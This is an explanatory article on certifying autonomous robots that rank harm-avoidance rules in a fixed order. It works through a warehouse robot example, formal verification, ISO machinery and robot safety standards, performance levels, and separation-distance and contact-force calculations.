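# Certifying a fixed ranking of harm-avoidance rules in autonomous robots

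## What it means to certify a ranking of harm rules

Some autonomous robots choose what to do by ranking rules in a fixed order of importance. A lower rule counts only when the robot's options tie on every rule above it, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one. This appeals for robots that work near people because avoiding harm to people can be ranked above following orders, keeping to schedules, and protecting goods or the robot's own casing. To certify such a robot, an independent body has to state that it meets certain requirements. It is fairly clear what those requirements are for a brake or a guard rail, but not for a ranking.

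The best-known ranking comes from fiction. In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws. A robot must not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the first law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes the laws as a literary device for exposing the flaws of such a system, not as a proposal. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), much of Asimov's book *I, Robot* is about what goes wrong when someone changes the strength or order of the rules.

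Robotics researchers use Asimov's laws as a test code. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a robot controller around the laws because they are familiar and simple, but stated explicitly that they do not consider them a viable code of machine ethics. The laws give no way to choose when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one. Read literally, they would stop a surgical robot from making the first incision, and might stop a driverless car from driving at all, because traffic always carries some risk of injury. The car's problem can arise in any ranking that puts harm avoidance first. If the top rule responds to every risk, however small, the lower rules rarely affect what the robot does.

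### Comparing two actions

Mathematically, a ranking of rules orders actions lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Each action $a$ gets a number $v_i(a)$ for how badly it would break rule $i$, with zero for no violation. Action $a$ beats action $b$ if there is some rule $k$ on which $v_k(a) < v_k(b)$, while $v_i(a) = v_i(b)$ for every rule $i$ ranked above $k$.

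Suppose someone orders a robot under Asimov's laws to stand at a spot beside a furnace. Action A takes it to within one metre of the spot and scorches its casing. Action B stops two metres away and does no damage. Their scores on the three laws, in order, are (0, 1, 8) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B. They tie on the first law. On the second, 1 is less than 2, so A ranks above B regardless of their third-law scores.

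With a weighted sum, the choice can depend on the amount of damage. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, A scores 18 and B scores 20, so A still wins. If the damage rises from 8 to 12, A scores 22 and B wins. The ranking picks A in both cases, and would still do so if the damage were 12,000. This makes a ranking dependable, but can also lead to foolish choices. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, point out that suitable weights can reproduce a strict order. This works as long as the scores for lower-ranked harms have a known maximum and those for higher-ranked harms change in steps of a known minimum size.

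Real sensors make exact ties rare, so designers often have to decide what counts as a tie. Bremner and colleagues treat two tasks as tied on a rule when both are good enough, for instance when both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from the danger. They did this to stop small changes in sensor readings from affecting behaviour too much. The thresholds are therefore part of the ranking, and anyone who checks the order of the rules has to check the thresholds too.

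### A robot in a warehouse

Take a wheeled robot with an arm that moves goods in a warehouse where staff walk about. Its rules, in order, are:

1. Do not injure a person by contact.
2. Do not leave a person in danger that the robot could avert.
3. Obey staff.
4. Avoid damage to goods and to itself.

Asimov's first law forbids both injuring people and failing to rescue them, but the warehouse ranking puts avoiding injury above rescue. Dennis and colleagues discuss a robot that predicts a person is about to walk into a hole. A safe person scores 0, a person in a collision 4 and a person in the hole 10, so the robot should accept a collision to prevent the fall. The warehouse robot must not do this if the collision would injure someone, however deep the hole, and mathematics cannot determine which behaviour is right.

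Now suppose a supervisor orders the robot to take a crate to the loading bay, and a worker ahead of it is walking backwards towards the bay's open edge. With invented scores, the options might look like this:

| Candidate action | Contact injury | Danger left | Disobedience | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep delivering the crate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop where it is | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive into the gap and sound the horn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
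| Push the worker back with the arm | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One way to program the choice is to filter the actions by each priority in turn, as Dennis and colleagues did. The robot keeps the actions that score best on the top priority, then keeps the best of those on the next. The first rule removes the push. The second leaves only the drive into the gap, so the last two rules don't affect the choice. Stopping, the usual safe response of an industrial machine, does badly under this ranking.

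The scores come from a chain of equipment and software. Software uses measurements from a laser scanner and cameras to estimate where the robot and the people are. A planner proposes candidate actions. A prediction step simulates each one, including what the people nearby will probably do, and assigns the scores. The decision module, the only part that contains the ranking, compares the scores and picks an action. Motion control converts that action into wheel speeds and joint movements. Safety functions run alongside these steps and can slow or stop the machine whatever action the decision module has picked.

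So the ranking can only choose among the candidate actions it is given. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implemented system for explicit ethical reasoning to an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which could veto an attack that the underlying system proposed. A veto may be enough for the rule against contact injury, but it is not enough for the rule about danger, because the ranking cannot select "drive into the gap" if nobody has put it on the list. Bremner and colleagues added a planner for this. When every proposed task would let the person get too close to danger, the planner generates three points at which the robot could step into the person's path.

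The safety functions also limit the ranking's effect, because they can override the action it selects. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a wheeled inspection robot whose ordinary navigation software turns laser scans into velocity commands. A separate program, which doesn't use a ranking, reads the same scans and stops the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A similar function in the warehouse, set to a larger distance, could halt the robot on its way to the gap because it was getting close to the worker. The robot would then carry out the second row of the table even though the decision module had picked the third.

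### Verification, validation and formal methods

Verification means showing that a system meets a written specification. For the warehouse robot, one requirement might be that the decision module never picks an action that scores worse on contact injury than another candidate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines verification slightly differently, as confirmation of truthfulness through objective evidence that specified requirements have been met. Engineers and assessors may therefore mean slightly different things by the word.

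Validation means showing that the specification and the system suit their real use. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give an example of how it can fail in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They programmed a smart home with the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had entered electricity use as a bad effect worth 1 point, against 10 for people being safe. When the house caught fire in the dark, people needed the lights on to get out. Using electricity was now a means to keeping people safe, so the system, applying the principle correctly, ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem when reading the rules, and conclude that sign-off by the people affected is not sufficient.

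Formal methods are mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, designing and checking systems. The strongest of them cover every case within a model of the system, whereas testing covers only a sample of the system's behavior. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found model checking in 130 of them, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18.

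Model checking automatically searches every state of a model to see whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample, a step-by-step route to the failure. The method suits rankings well because the decision module's choice depends only on which action scores better on each rule, not on the exact scores. With two candidate actions, each rule has three possible results (the first is better, the second is better, or they tie), so four rules give 81 cases. With three candidates, each rule has 13 possible orders, ties included, so four rules give 28,561 cases. A computer can check all of them. The value of the result still depends on the quality of the model and the stated property.

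Theorem proving replaces the search with a proof that a computer checks line by line. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible distance between a robot and a person. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) rated theorem proving the most demanding formal method for users, partly because a failed proof does not automatically produce a counterexample.

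A runtime monitor is software that checks a robot while it operates and reacts when a stated condition fails. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe one that tracked the distance between an overhead robot and a person in a simulated warehouse. Detecting an injury is too late to prevent it, so a monitor for contact harm has to detect something earlier, such as a shrinking gap.

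### Four claims under one word

*What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), defines certification as third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons. An attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the product, so a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control does not qualify. If the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page that reproduces the ISO/IEC text, warns that an attestation does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

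ISO/IEC also allow a wide range of things to be the object of the assessment, including a whole product, a design, a set of data or a single claim. A certificate for "the ranking" could therefore be perfectly genuine and cover very little. A maker who says that a robot's ranking has a certificate might mean any of these:

1. The ranking is well formed.
2. The software follows the ranking.
3. The physical robot follows the ranking.
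4. Following the ranking makes the risk acceptable.

A well-formed ranking always gives a usable answer, so it must contain no circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This can be shown mathematically, without running a robot. In a supplement to their paper, Bremner and colleagues gave informal proofs that their comparisons never form a circle, on modest assumptions about how distances behave. This mattered in practice because their software does not apply its selection rule when there is no best task. Plain lexicographic order on fixed scores cannot produce a circle, but adding tolerances for near-ties can. A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked, so it can fail to yield a single winner.

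Whether the software follows the ranking is a separate question, because code can implement a sound ranking incorrectly. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) discusses a humanoid robot programmed with Asimov's laws and warns that one typing error in its scoring functions could reverse the robot's priorities. The right evidence is verification of the decision module, and researchers have published such proofs for small modules. It helps a great deal if the code makes the order of the rules explicit. According to Fisher and colleagues, priorities can be verified if a decision component represents them explicitly, and the alternative is to test the system in scenarios and observe its behavior.

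A proof about the decision module does not cover what the robot physically does. Fisher, Dennis and Webster write in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that their method's guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its overall effects". If the warehouse robot's cameras miss the worker, the danger score is zero for every candidate, and the module correctly continues the delivery. Dennis and colleagues recount an early experiment in which a small wheeled robot tried to divert other robots, standing in for people, that were heading towards a hole. With one robot to rescue, it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, depending on sensor noise and on which moved first. That controller used a weighted sum, but a strict ranking would have faced the same noise and shortage of time. Assessing the whole robot requires physical evidence of how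 often the sensors detect people, how long the software takes and how far the robot travels before it stops. Benjumea and colleagues tested their robot in simulation and in the laboratory, and state that their framework does not verify low-level sensor processing, the software that passes messages between components, or the safety of the system as a whole.

The claim about acceptable risk is the closest to what industrial and service robot standards address, and the ranking contributes least to it. In machinery safety, risk combines how severe a harm is with how likely it is. A ranking records which harms matter more, but not how often they will happen. A warehouse robot could follow its four rules perfectly and still hurt someone every month because it drives so fast that, when a person steps out, every action it can choose involves contact. A robot with no ranking could be acceptably safe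 if it worked behind a locked fence. The evidence for acceptable risk is a risk assessment of the particular robot in the particular building, safety functions of known reliability, which the standards grade in performance levels, and validation with the people who work there.

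## Doing the risk assessment that robot standards require

To judge whether a robot is acceptably safe, an assessor needs to know which hazards it brings into the building and how serious they are. Whether or not the robot ranks harm-avoidance rules, its maker has to identify and assess these hazards using the procedure in ISO 12100, the basic machinery safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2010 edition is in force. In June 2026, ISO's *Safety of machinery* status page showed that the second vote on a replacement had closed. The replacement draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the procedure and adds material on AI, cybersecurity and remote software updates. The clauses described below come from this draft.

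### Which standard covers which robot

ISO 12100 applies to all machinery. More specific standards take precedence over it where they differ, and the maker has to work out which of them apply.

| Standard | What it covers | Relevance to the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their applications | The arm and the work it does |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | The wheeled base |
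| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; after revision, service robots generally | None while it does industrial work |

A robot's category depends on its purpose. ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guide to applying ISO 13482, lists a warehouse mobile robot among robots for industrial environments, but a similar machine that fetched and carried in a home would be a "mobile servant robot". For ISO 10218, industrial environments are workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. If the warehouse let customers into its aisles, the maker would have to reconsider which standards apply.

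Two industrial standards also apply to a robot arm mounted on a driverless truck or a mobile platform. Part 1 of ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover the hazards caused by the robot's mobility, so the maker has to show conformity for the arm and the wheels under different standards, even though one ranking may control both.

The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2020 (ISO, 2014). A revision will extend it to service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and its *Robotics* status page still listed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026. ISO is also developing ISO 25874, which will set requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to the British Standards Institution's page *ISO/NP 25874*, it is meant to be a general standard that sits below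 ISO 12100. ISO says the new standard excludes robots that ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 already cover.

### From the limits of the machine to tolerable risk

The designer starts by defining the limits of the machine, which include its purpose, range of movement and working life, and the people who may be near it. ISO's draft groups these people by how much they are likely to know: operators of neighbouring machines, office staff who know the site rules, and visitors who may know neither the machine nor the rules. If the robot uses machine learning, the limits may also include the type of training data.

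Limits on how and where a robot is used can remove hazards from the assessment before anyone builds a safeguard. ISO's 2019 guide gives the example of a wheeled, one-armed home robot for elderly people that weighs 150 kg and has a top speed of 1 m/s. Its limits rule out steps, slopes of 5 degrees or more, and sharp or very hot objects. But the designer cannot rule out everything inconvenient, because the assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. This means misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, which could easily include someone handing a household robot a knife.

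Next the designer identifies hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and in every task, including cleaning and clearing jams. For the warehouse robot, these might include the base crushing a leg against a rack, the arm hitting someone's head, a crate sliding off during a hard stop, and a battery fire. The designer has to consider both intended operation and malfunctions. The draft lists software errors, cybersecurity breaches and "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the causes of malfunction.

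A ranking adds hazards from both malfunctions and intended behaviour. A coding error that swaps two rules is a malfunction. But when the robot drives into the gap between a worker and the edge of the loading bay, it is doing what its designers intended, and it is a heavy machine moving towards a person. The assessment needs an entry for that movement, including what happens if the robot misjudges the gap. Proving that the movement was correct under the ranking would not remove the hazard.

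For each hazard, the designer then estimates risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. ISO requires the estimate to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it isn't very likely. According to the draft, the designer can use numbers when good data exist, but in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible. Under the draft, a clean accident record also does not establish that the risk is low, which matters for any new kind of robot.

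ISO's 2019 guide uses a chart to rate risk from 1 to 6, based on severity, exposure, the likelihood of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm. A score of 1 or 2 is low risk and a score of 5 or 6 is high. The manufacturer decides which scores are acceptable, normally with a justification, which leaves a lot to judgement. ISO defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least in line with the law. A note adds that this is usually the point at which further feasible measures or spending would not significantly reduce the risk.

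If the risk is still too high, the designer reduces it and assesses it again. Measures that reduce one risk can create new hazards, which the designer must also address. For example, a stop that prevents a collision may throw a crate onto the worker.

The designer also has to consider whether people will have a reason to defeat a measure, for example because it slows production. This is a problem for a ranking that puts harm avoidance first. If the warehouse robot stops whenever contact is conceivable, staff will look for a way to switch that behaviour off, and if they succeed, the rule will protect nobody, whatever its rank.

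### A fixed order of design measures

ISO 12100 has a strict-looking priority of its own, called the three-step method. The designer has to apply risk-reduction measures in this order:

1. Inherently safe design, such as less speed, less weight or wider gaps.
2. Safeguards, such as fences and sensors that stop the machine, together with complementary measures such as emergency stops.
3. Information for users, such as warnings, instructions and training requirements.

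A designer may move to the second step only when design cannot practicably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. In the warehouse, this means separating the robot's route from the walkways before relying on a laser scanner, and fitting the scanner before relying on a sign. Design comes first because safe design features are likely to stay effective, whereas safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions.

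This fixed order ranks the measures that a designer can take. It doesn't rank harms or determine which action a running robot chooses. A maker could follow all three steps and still program the robot to protect crates ahead of people's feet, provided that other measures made the resulting risk tolerable. A robot with a faultless ranking of harms could also fail the assessment because its maker put up warning signs when a slower motor would have been enough. An assessor who sees "follows the ISO hierarchy" in a maker's file should therefore ask which hierarchy the maker means.

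The same draft also contains something closer to a ranking. Designers have to take four factors into account in order of preference: safety throughout the machine's life, its ability to do its job, its usability, and its costs. They can stop reducing risk once it is tolerable, so this is not a strict lexicographic order over designs, in which no saving could justify even the smallest increase in risk. Tolerable risk works rather like the "good enough" thresholds that Bremner and colleagues used to make their robot treat two tasks as tied. What counts as tolerable also depends partly on feasibility and expense.

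### Giving a safety function its performance level

Unlike a fence, a scanner that stops a robot's wheels depends on a control system, and its failure could put someone in danger. Such a risk-reduction measure is a safety function, and ISO 13849-1 provides a way to decide how reliable it must be. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), is the fourth. It applies only to the safety-related parts of control systems, so it doesn't assign performance levels to hazards such as slippery floors.

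The designer answers three questions. Is the likely injury slight and reversible, or serious and irreversible? Are people exposed to the hazard seldom, or often or for long periods? Can they avoid the harm, or scarcely? An unofficial online summary, *ISO 13849-1:2023*, lays out the answers as a table. Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour |
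|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, seldom exposed, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | Slight injury with both, or serious injury with neither | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | Serious injury with one of the two | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | Serious injury with both | Below 10⁻⁷ |

This method is equivalent to a weighted sum. Let $S$, $F$ and $P$ be 1 for serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance, and 0 otherwise. The level then follows from $2S + F + P$, with 0 giving level a and 4 giving level e. A slight injury that people are often exposed to and can hardly avoid therefore requires the same reliability as a serious injury that they are rarely exposed to and can avoid. A strict ranking with serious injury at the top would never let exposure and difficulty of avoidance make up for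 lower severity in this way. The two methods serve different purposes, since one grades safety functions and the other picks actions, but a maker shouldn't present the performance levels as support for the ranking's order.

One risk is that the warehouse robot crushes a worker's leg against a rack. Suppose the loaded robot weighs 300 kg and travels at 1.5 m/s in narrow aisles. The injury could be serious, staff use the aisles all day, and a worker with a rack behind them has little chance of getting away. A stopping function would therefore need performance level e.

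The three-step method requires the maker to try safe design first. Suppose the maker gears the wheels so that the robot cannot exceed 0.5 m/s, and the warehouse widens the aisles so that people can step aside. The designer answers the three questions after counting the measures already in place. The robot can still break a leg and people are still often nearby, but they can now usually avoid the robot, so the required level falls to d. If software enforced the speed limit instead of gearing, the limit would itself be a safety function with a required level.

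Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year, that is fewer than one failure in about 167 years, but a fleet of 100 such robots could have one as often as every 20 months. A dangerous failure here means the stopping function no longer works when someone needs it. Whether it injures anyone depends on whether a person is in the robot's way before somebody notices the fault.

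These calculations look more exact than they are. Changing one answer about avoidance changes the required failure rate by a factor of ten. What the avoidance question covers has also changed. ISO's 2019 guide counts the likelihood of a hazardous event under exposure, while the 2025 draft of ISO 12100 counts it under avoidance, in line with the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. Nix (2023), in *Safety of Machinery*, criticises other parts of that edition, including a new way to assign a level and a failure rate to components without failure data. An assessor should find out where the numbers came from and which edition the maker used.

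### Whether the decision module is a safety function

Whether the ranking must reach performance level d depends on what the maker relies on to protect people. If a separate scanner stops the robot before it reaches anyone, the maker can attribute the risk reduction to the scanner and none to the ranking. If the maker relies on the rule "do not injure a person by contact" to keep the robot from touching people, a failure of that rule would raise the risk. The whole chain of cameras, prediction software, decision module and brakes would then have to reach level d.

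That would be hard to show. The failure rate mainly describes hardware that breaks at random. Software with two rules in the wrong order has a systematic fault, meaning that it fails in the same way every time the relevant situation arises. ISO's draft requires makers to keep both random and systematic failures sufficiently unlikely when a programmable system carries out a safety function. A proof that the decision module follows its ranking is good evidence against one kind of systematic fault, but the maker still needs separate evidence for the rest of the chain.

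A ranking is also hard to specify as a safety function. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), lists what such a specification must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction that brings about a safe state, and the required performance level. The scanner's specification is easy to write. If a person comes within the set distance, the wheels must stop, and the function must meet performance level d. The ranking has no such fixed reaction. With the same worker in the same place, the decision module might make the robot stop, drive on or move into the gap, depending on which other options the planner has generated.

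The easier course is to keep the certified stop separate and use the ranking only to choose among the movements the stop permits. The assessor can then examine a small, conventional safety function. The drawbacks are that the stop may block some rescues and that the assessment cannot count the ranking as reducing risk from the robot.

### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts with new ones. Part 1 covers the robot alone, as an incomplete machine. Part 2, also titled *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot in its application, including the gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery.

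Part 1 now divides robots into Class I and Class II for their functional safety requirements, which cover safety functions and the control systems behind them. It includes a test for the maximum force that each arm of a Class I robot can exert. The new edition also has a binding annex that sets out safety functions, including protective stops, speed-limit monitoring, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and distance. In Part 2, a binding annex gives performance requirements for safety functions, and another annex works through an example of how to determine the required level. An assessor can go through these functions one at a time, but choosing actions by a ranking of harms is not among them.

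Both parts now include cybersecurity, to the extent that it affects safety. This matters for a ranking because anyone who can edit its thresholds or swap two of its rules can change how the robot treats people. Under ISO's draft of the general machinery standard, a breach counts as a possible trigger of a hazardous event, not as a new type of hazard. The draft also requires makers to validate remote software updates that can affect safety. A maker who sends a revised ranking to robots already in use should expect to redo part of the assessment.

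The other large change concerns people and robots that share a workspace. In 2016 ISO put its requirements for this in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It has now moved most of them into Part 2, including the methods for keeping a safe distance and limiting contact forces. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that makers and integrators can develop, verify and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot. The same arm may be more dangerous carrying a small hot metal bolt than a large box of paper tissues. Likewise, a maker cannot establish that a ranking is safe for every building and every load by examining the robot alone.

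### Whether the standards have a place for a ranking of harms

ISO 12100 covers only part of the warehouse ranking. The rule against contact injury fits well, because the standard deals with physical injury and damage to health from machinery. The rule about rescuing people is mostly out of scope, because the edge of the loading bay is a hazard of the building. It would be in scope if the worker were backing towards the edge to get away from the robot. Obeying staff is part of the robot's function, and becomes a safety matter only when following or refusing an order could hurt someone. Damage to goods or to the robot is entirely out of scope, although ISO notes that the same procedure can be used for property.

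The published contents of the two parts of ISO 10218 list no clause on ranking harms. The standards do set other priorities. For example, ISO's draft standard for all machinery gives safety functions that someone starts at the machine, such as an emergency stop, precedence over remote-control functions. This rule determines which command takes effect, without comparing the harms that might follow.

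ISO 13482 comes closer because it covers several of the harms that a ranking might compare. The 2014 edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, deals mainly with hazards to people but extends, where appropriate, to domestic animals and property, which it treats as "safety-related objects". Its contents also list a clause on "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". The 2024 draft revision, ISO's *Robotics*, keeps this subject under the title "Autonomous decisions and actions", with subclauses on safe design, safeguards, information for users, and verification and validation.

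This clause has a different purpose from a ranking, although it is the most natural place for a maker to present one. According to BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, the clause's requirements should make incorrect decisions less likely and reduce the risk of injury when the robot does make one. In the guide's example, a passenger-carrying robot should check that its passenger is correctly seated before it moves off. Everyone agrees on the right answer in that case, whereas a ranking is most useful when every option does some harm and people may disagree about which is worst.

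A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes methods for testing the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions, according to BSI's *robotics application of iso 13482 safety related test methods*. Reliable decisions can still be bad if the criteria behind them are bad, and ISO's 2019 guide leaves those criteria to the manufacturer. The guide assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, partly because robots at the time made only simple decisions.

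The warehouse robot falls under the industrial standards, so even this clause does not apply to it directly. Its maker can borrow the approach, but has to use the general risk assessment to justify the ranking for each hazard in the building where the robot will work.

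## Protective stops, separation distances and force limits

The safety functions that protect people from a moving robot are much simpler than a ranking of rules. A protective stop halts the robot, speed and separation monitoring keeps it a calculated distance from people, and power and force limiting keeps any contact too weak to injure. Each function links one measurable condition to one response, so an assessor can test whether the response follows and estimate how often it won't, but that response is sometimes wrong for the situation.

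### How a protective stop starts and ends

A protective stop begins when a sensor detects a preset condition, such as a person inside an area monitored by a laser scanner. The controller brakes the wheels and the arm, and the robot stays still. In many designs, the motors keep their power during the stop, and a function called monitored standstill checks that nothing moves. An emergency stop begins when a person presses a button.

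*The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the machine-safety software company IBF Solutions, reports that ISO 10218-2 requires both a protective stop and an emergency stop. By default, the protective stop has to reach performance level d and the emergency stop only level c. This difference makes sense because staff rely on the protective stop whenever they walk past the robot, while the emergency stop is a backup that works only if someone reaches the button in time. Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. Both parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so authorities presume that a robot built to them meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

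Restarting can be as dangerous as failing to stop. If a worker has stepped behind a rack, out of the scanner's view, the area appears empty and the robot could drive into them. ISO therefore includes a clause on restart interlocks, which keep the robot still until someone deliberately resets it, and another on preventing people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space. Where the sensors can detect everyone who might be at risk, the robot can resume by itself. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, stops when they enter the protective field, and returns to full speed once the warning field is clear.

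Such a function is easy to test, and the assessor doesn't need to know why the robot is moving. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, a published test protocol, calls for recording the test with a high-speed camera. It also warns users to do the risk assessment first, because the test covers only one hazardous situation. The failure rate of the scanner, controller and brakes comes from component data.

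### Calculating the separation distance

Separation monitoring needs a number for "too close". ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification, gave a formula for it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce it as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The calculation is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026).

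Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate to a stop in 0.3 seconds, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot travels before the brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
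| $S_s$ | How far it travels while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection | Assumed | 0.20 |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position | Assumed | 0.05 |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Assumed | 0.05 |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.19 |

The division by two in the third row is valid only for even braking, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also assumes. If the brakes take effect late, the robot travels further and the maker has to use the measured stopping distance. The wheeled base also falls under the standard for driverless trucks, so this example illustrates the formula but would not determine the distance for a real warehouse.

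More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's movement. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, explain that when no sensor measures the person's speed, designers must assume 1.6 m/s at separations above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below that. People can move faster than these conventional values. Someone running at 2.5 m/s could reach the warehouse robot just before it stopped, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

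A lower assumed approach speed gives a shorter separation distance, so an assessor should check the basis for that speed. For a small robot arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other inputs and constant deceleration, the separation distance is about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 m/s it would be 0.53 metres.

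Each extra tenth of a second before the warehouse robot starts to brake adds 0.26 metres to the required separation distance, because the robot and the person both keep moving. Bricher and Müller measured the delay in a camera-based system by flashing a light and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its processing steps twice. The formula must use this worst-case delay, including any allowance for faulty hardware, because using an average would be unsafe.

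The gearing that the maker considered in the risk assessment would slow the robot from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s, which cuts the distance from 1.67 metres to 0.79 metres with the same braking force. The assumed braking is already fairly hard, at about a third of the acceleration due to gravity, and braking harder to save space might throw a crate off the robot.

A designer can turn the formula around to find how fast the robot may travel at a given distance $d$. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual version:

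$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT - v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $a$ is the robot's deceleration, $T$ is its reaction time and $C$ is the sum of the fixed margins. With the warehouse figures, the robot may approach a person at 1.0 m/s when it is 1.19 metres away, at 0.52 m/s when it is 0.8 metres away and at 0.23 m/s when it is 0.6 metres away. It must have stopped by the time it is 0.46 metres away.

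### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people, so it needs limits on how hard that contact can be. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that is free to recoil. Clamping is generally more dangerous because the force lasts longer and the robot's motor may keep pushing.

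Limits apply to both force and pressure. IBF Solutions explains that pressure matters most for sharp edges, such as the corner of a tool or workpiece, while force matters for broad contact, such as with a padded arm. A robot could therefore meet the force limit with a rounded gripper but exceed the pressure limit once it picks up a sheet of metal.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition lists limits for 29 body regions, based on tables of pain thresholds in the 2016 specification. The annex containing these limits is formally not binding, though the binding text refers to it. Integrators now have to measure forces and pressures in the finished application and specifically assess contact with the face and head. In 2016, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* stated that the values would probably change in later editions, but Hartmann and colleagues found that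 ISO had kept them. A robot counts as Class I, with lighter requirements for its safety functions, only if its arm weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm/s.

A force limit becomes a speed limit through the energy of the collision. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the inputs: the maximum force $F$, the stiffness $k$ of the body part, and the effective masses of the robot, $m_r$, and of the body part, $m_h$. If the tissue behaves like a spring, it absorbs energy $F^2/2k$ before the force reaches the limit. The energy available in the collision is $\mu v^2/2$, where $\mu = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)$. Setting the two equal gives

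$$v_{max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

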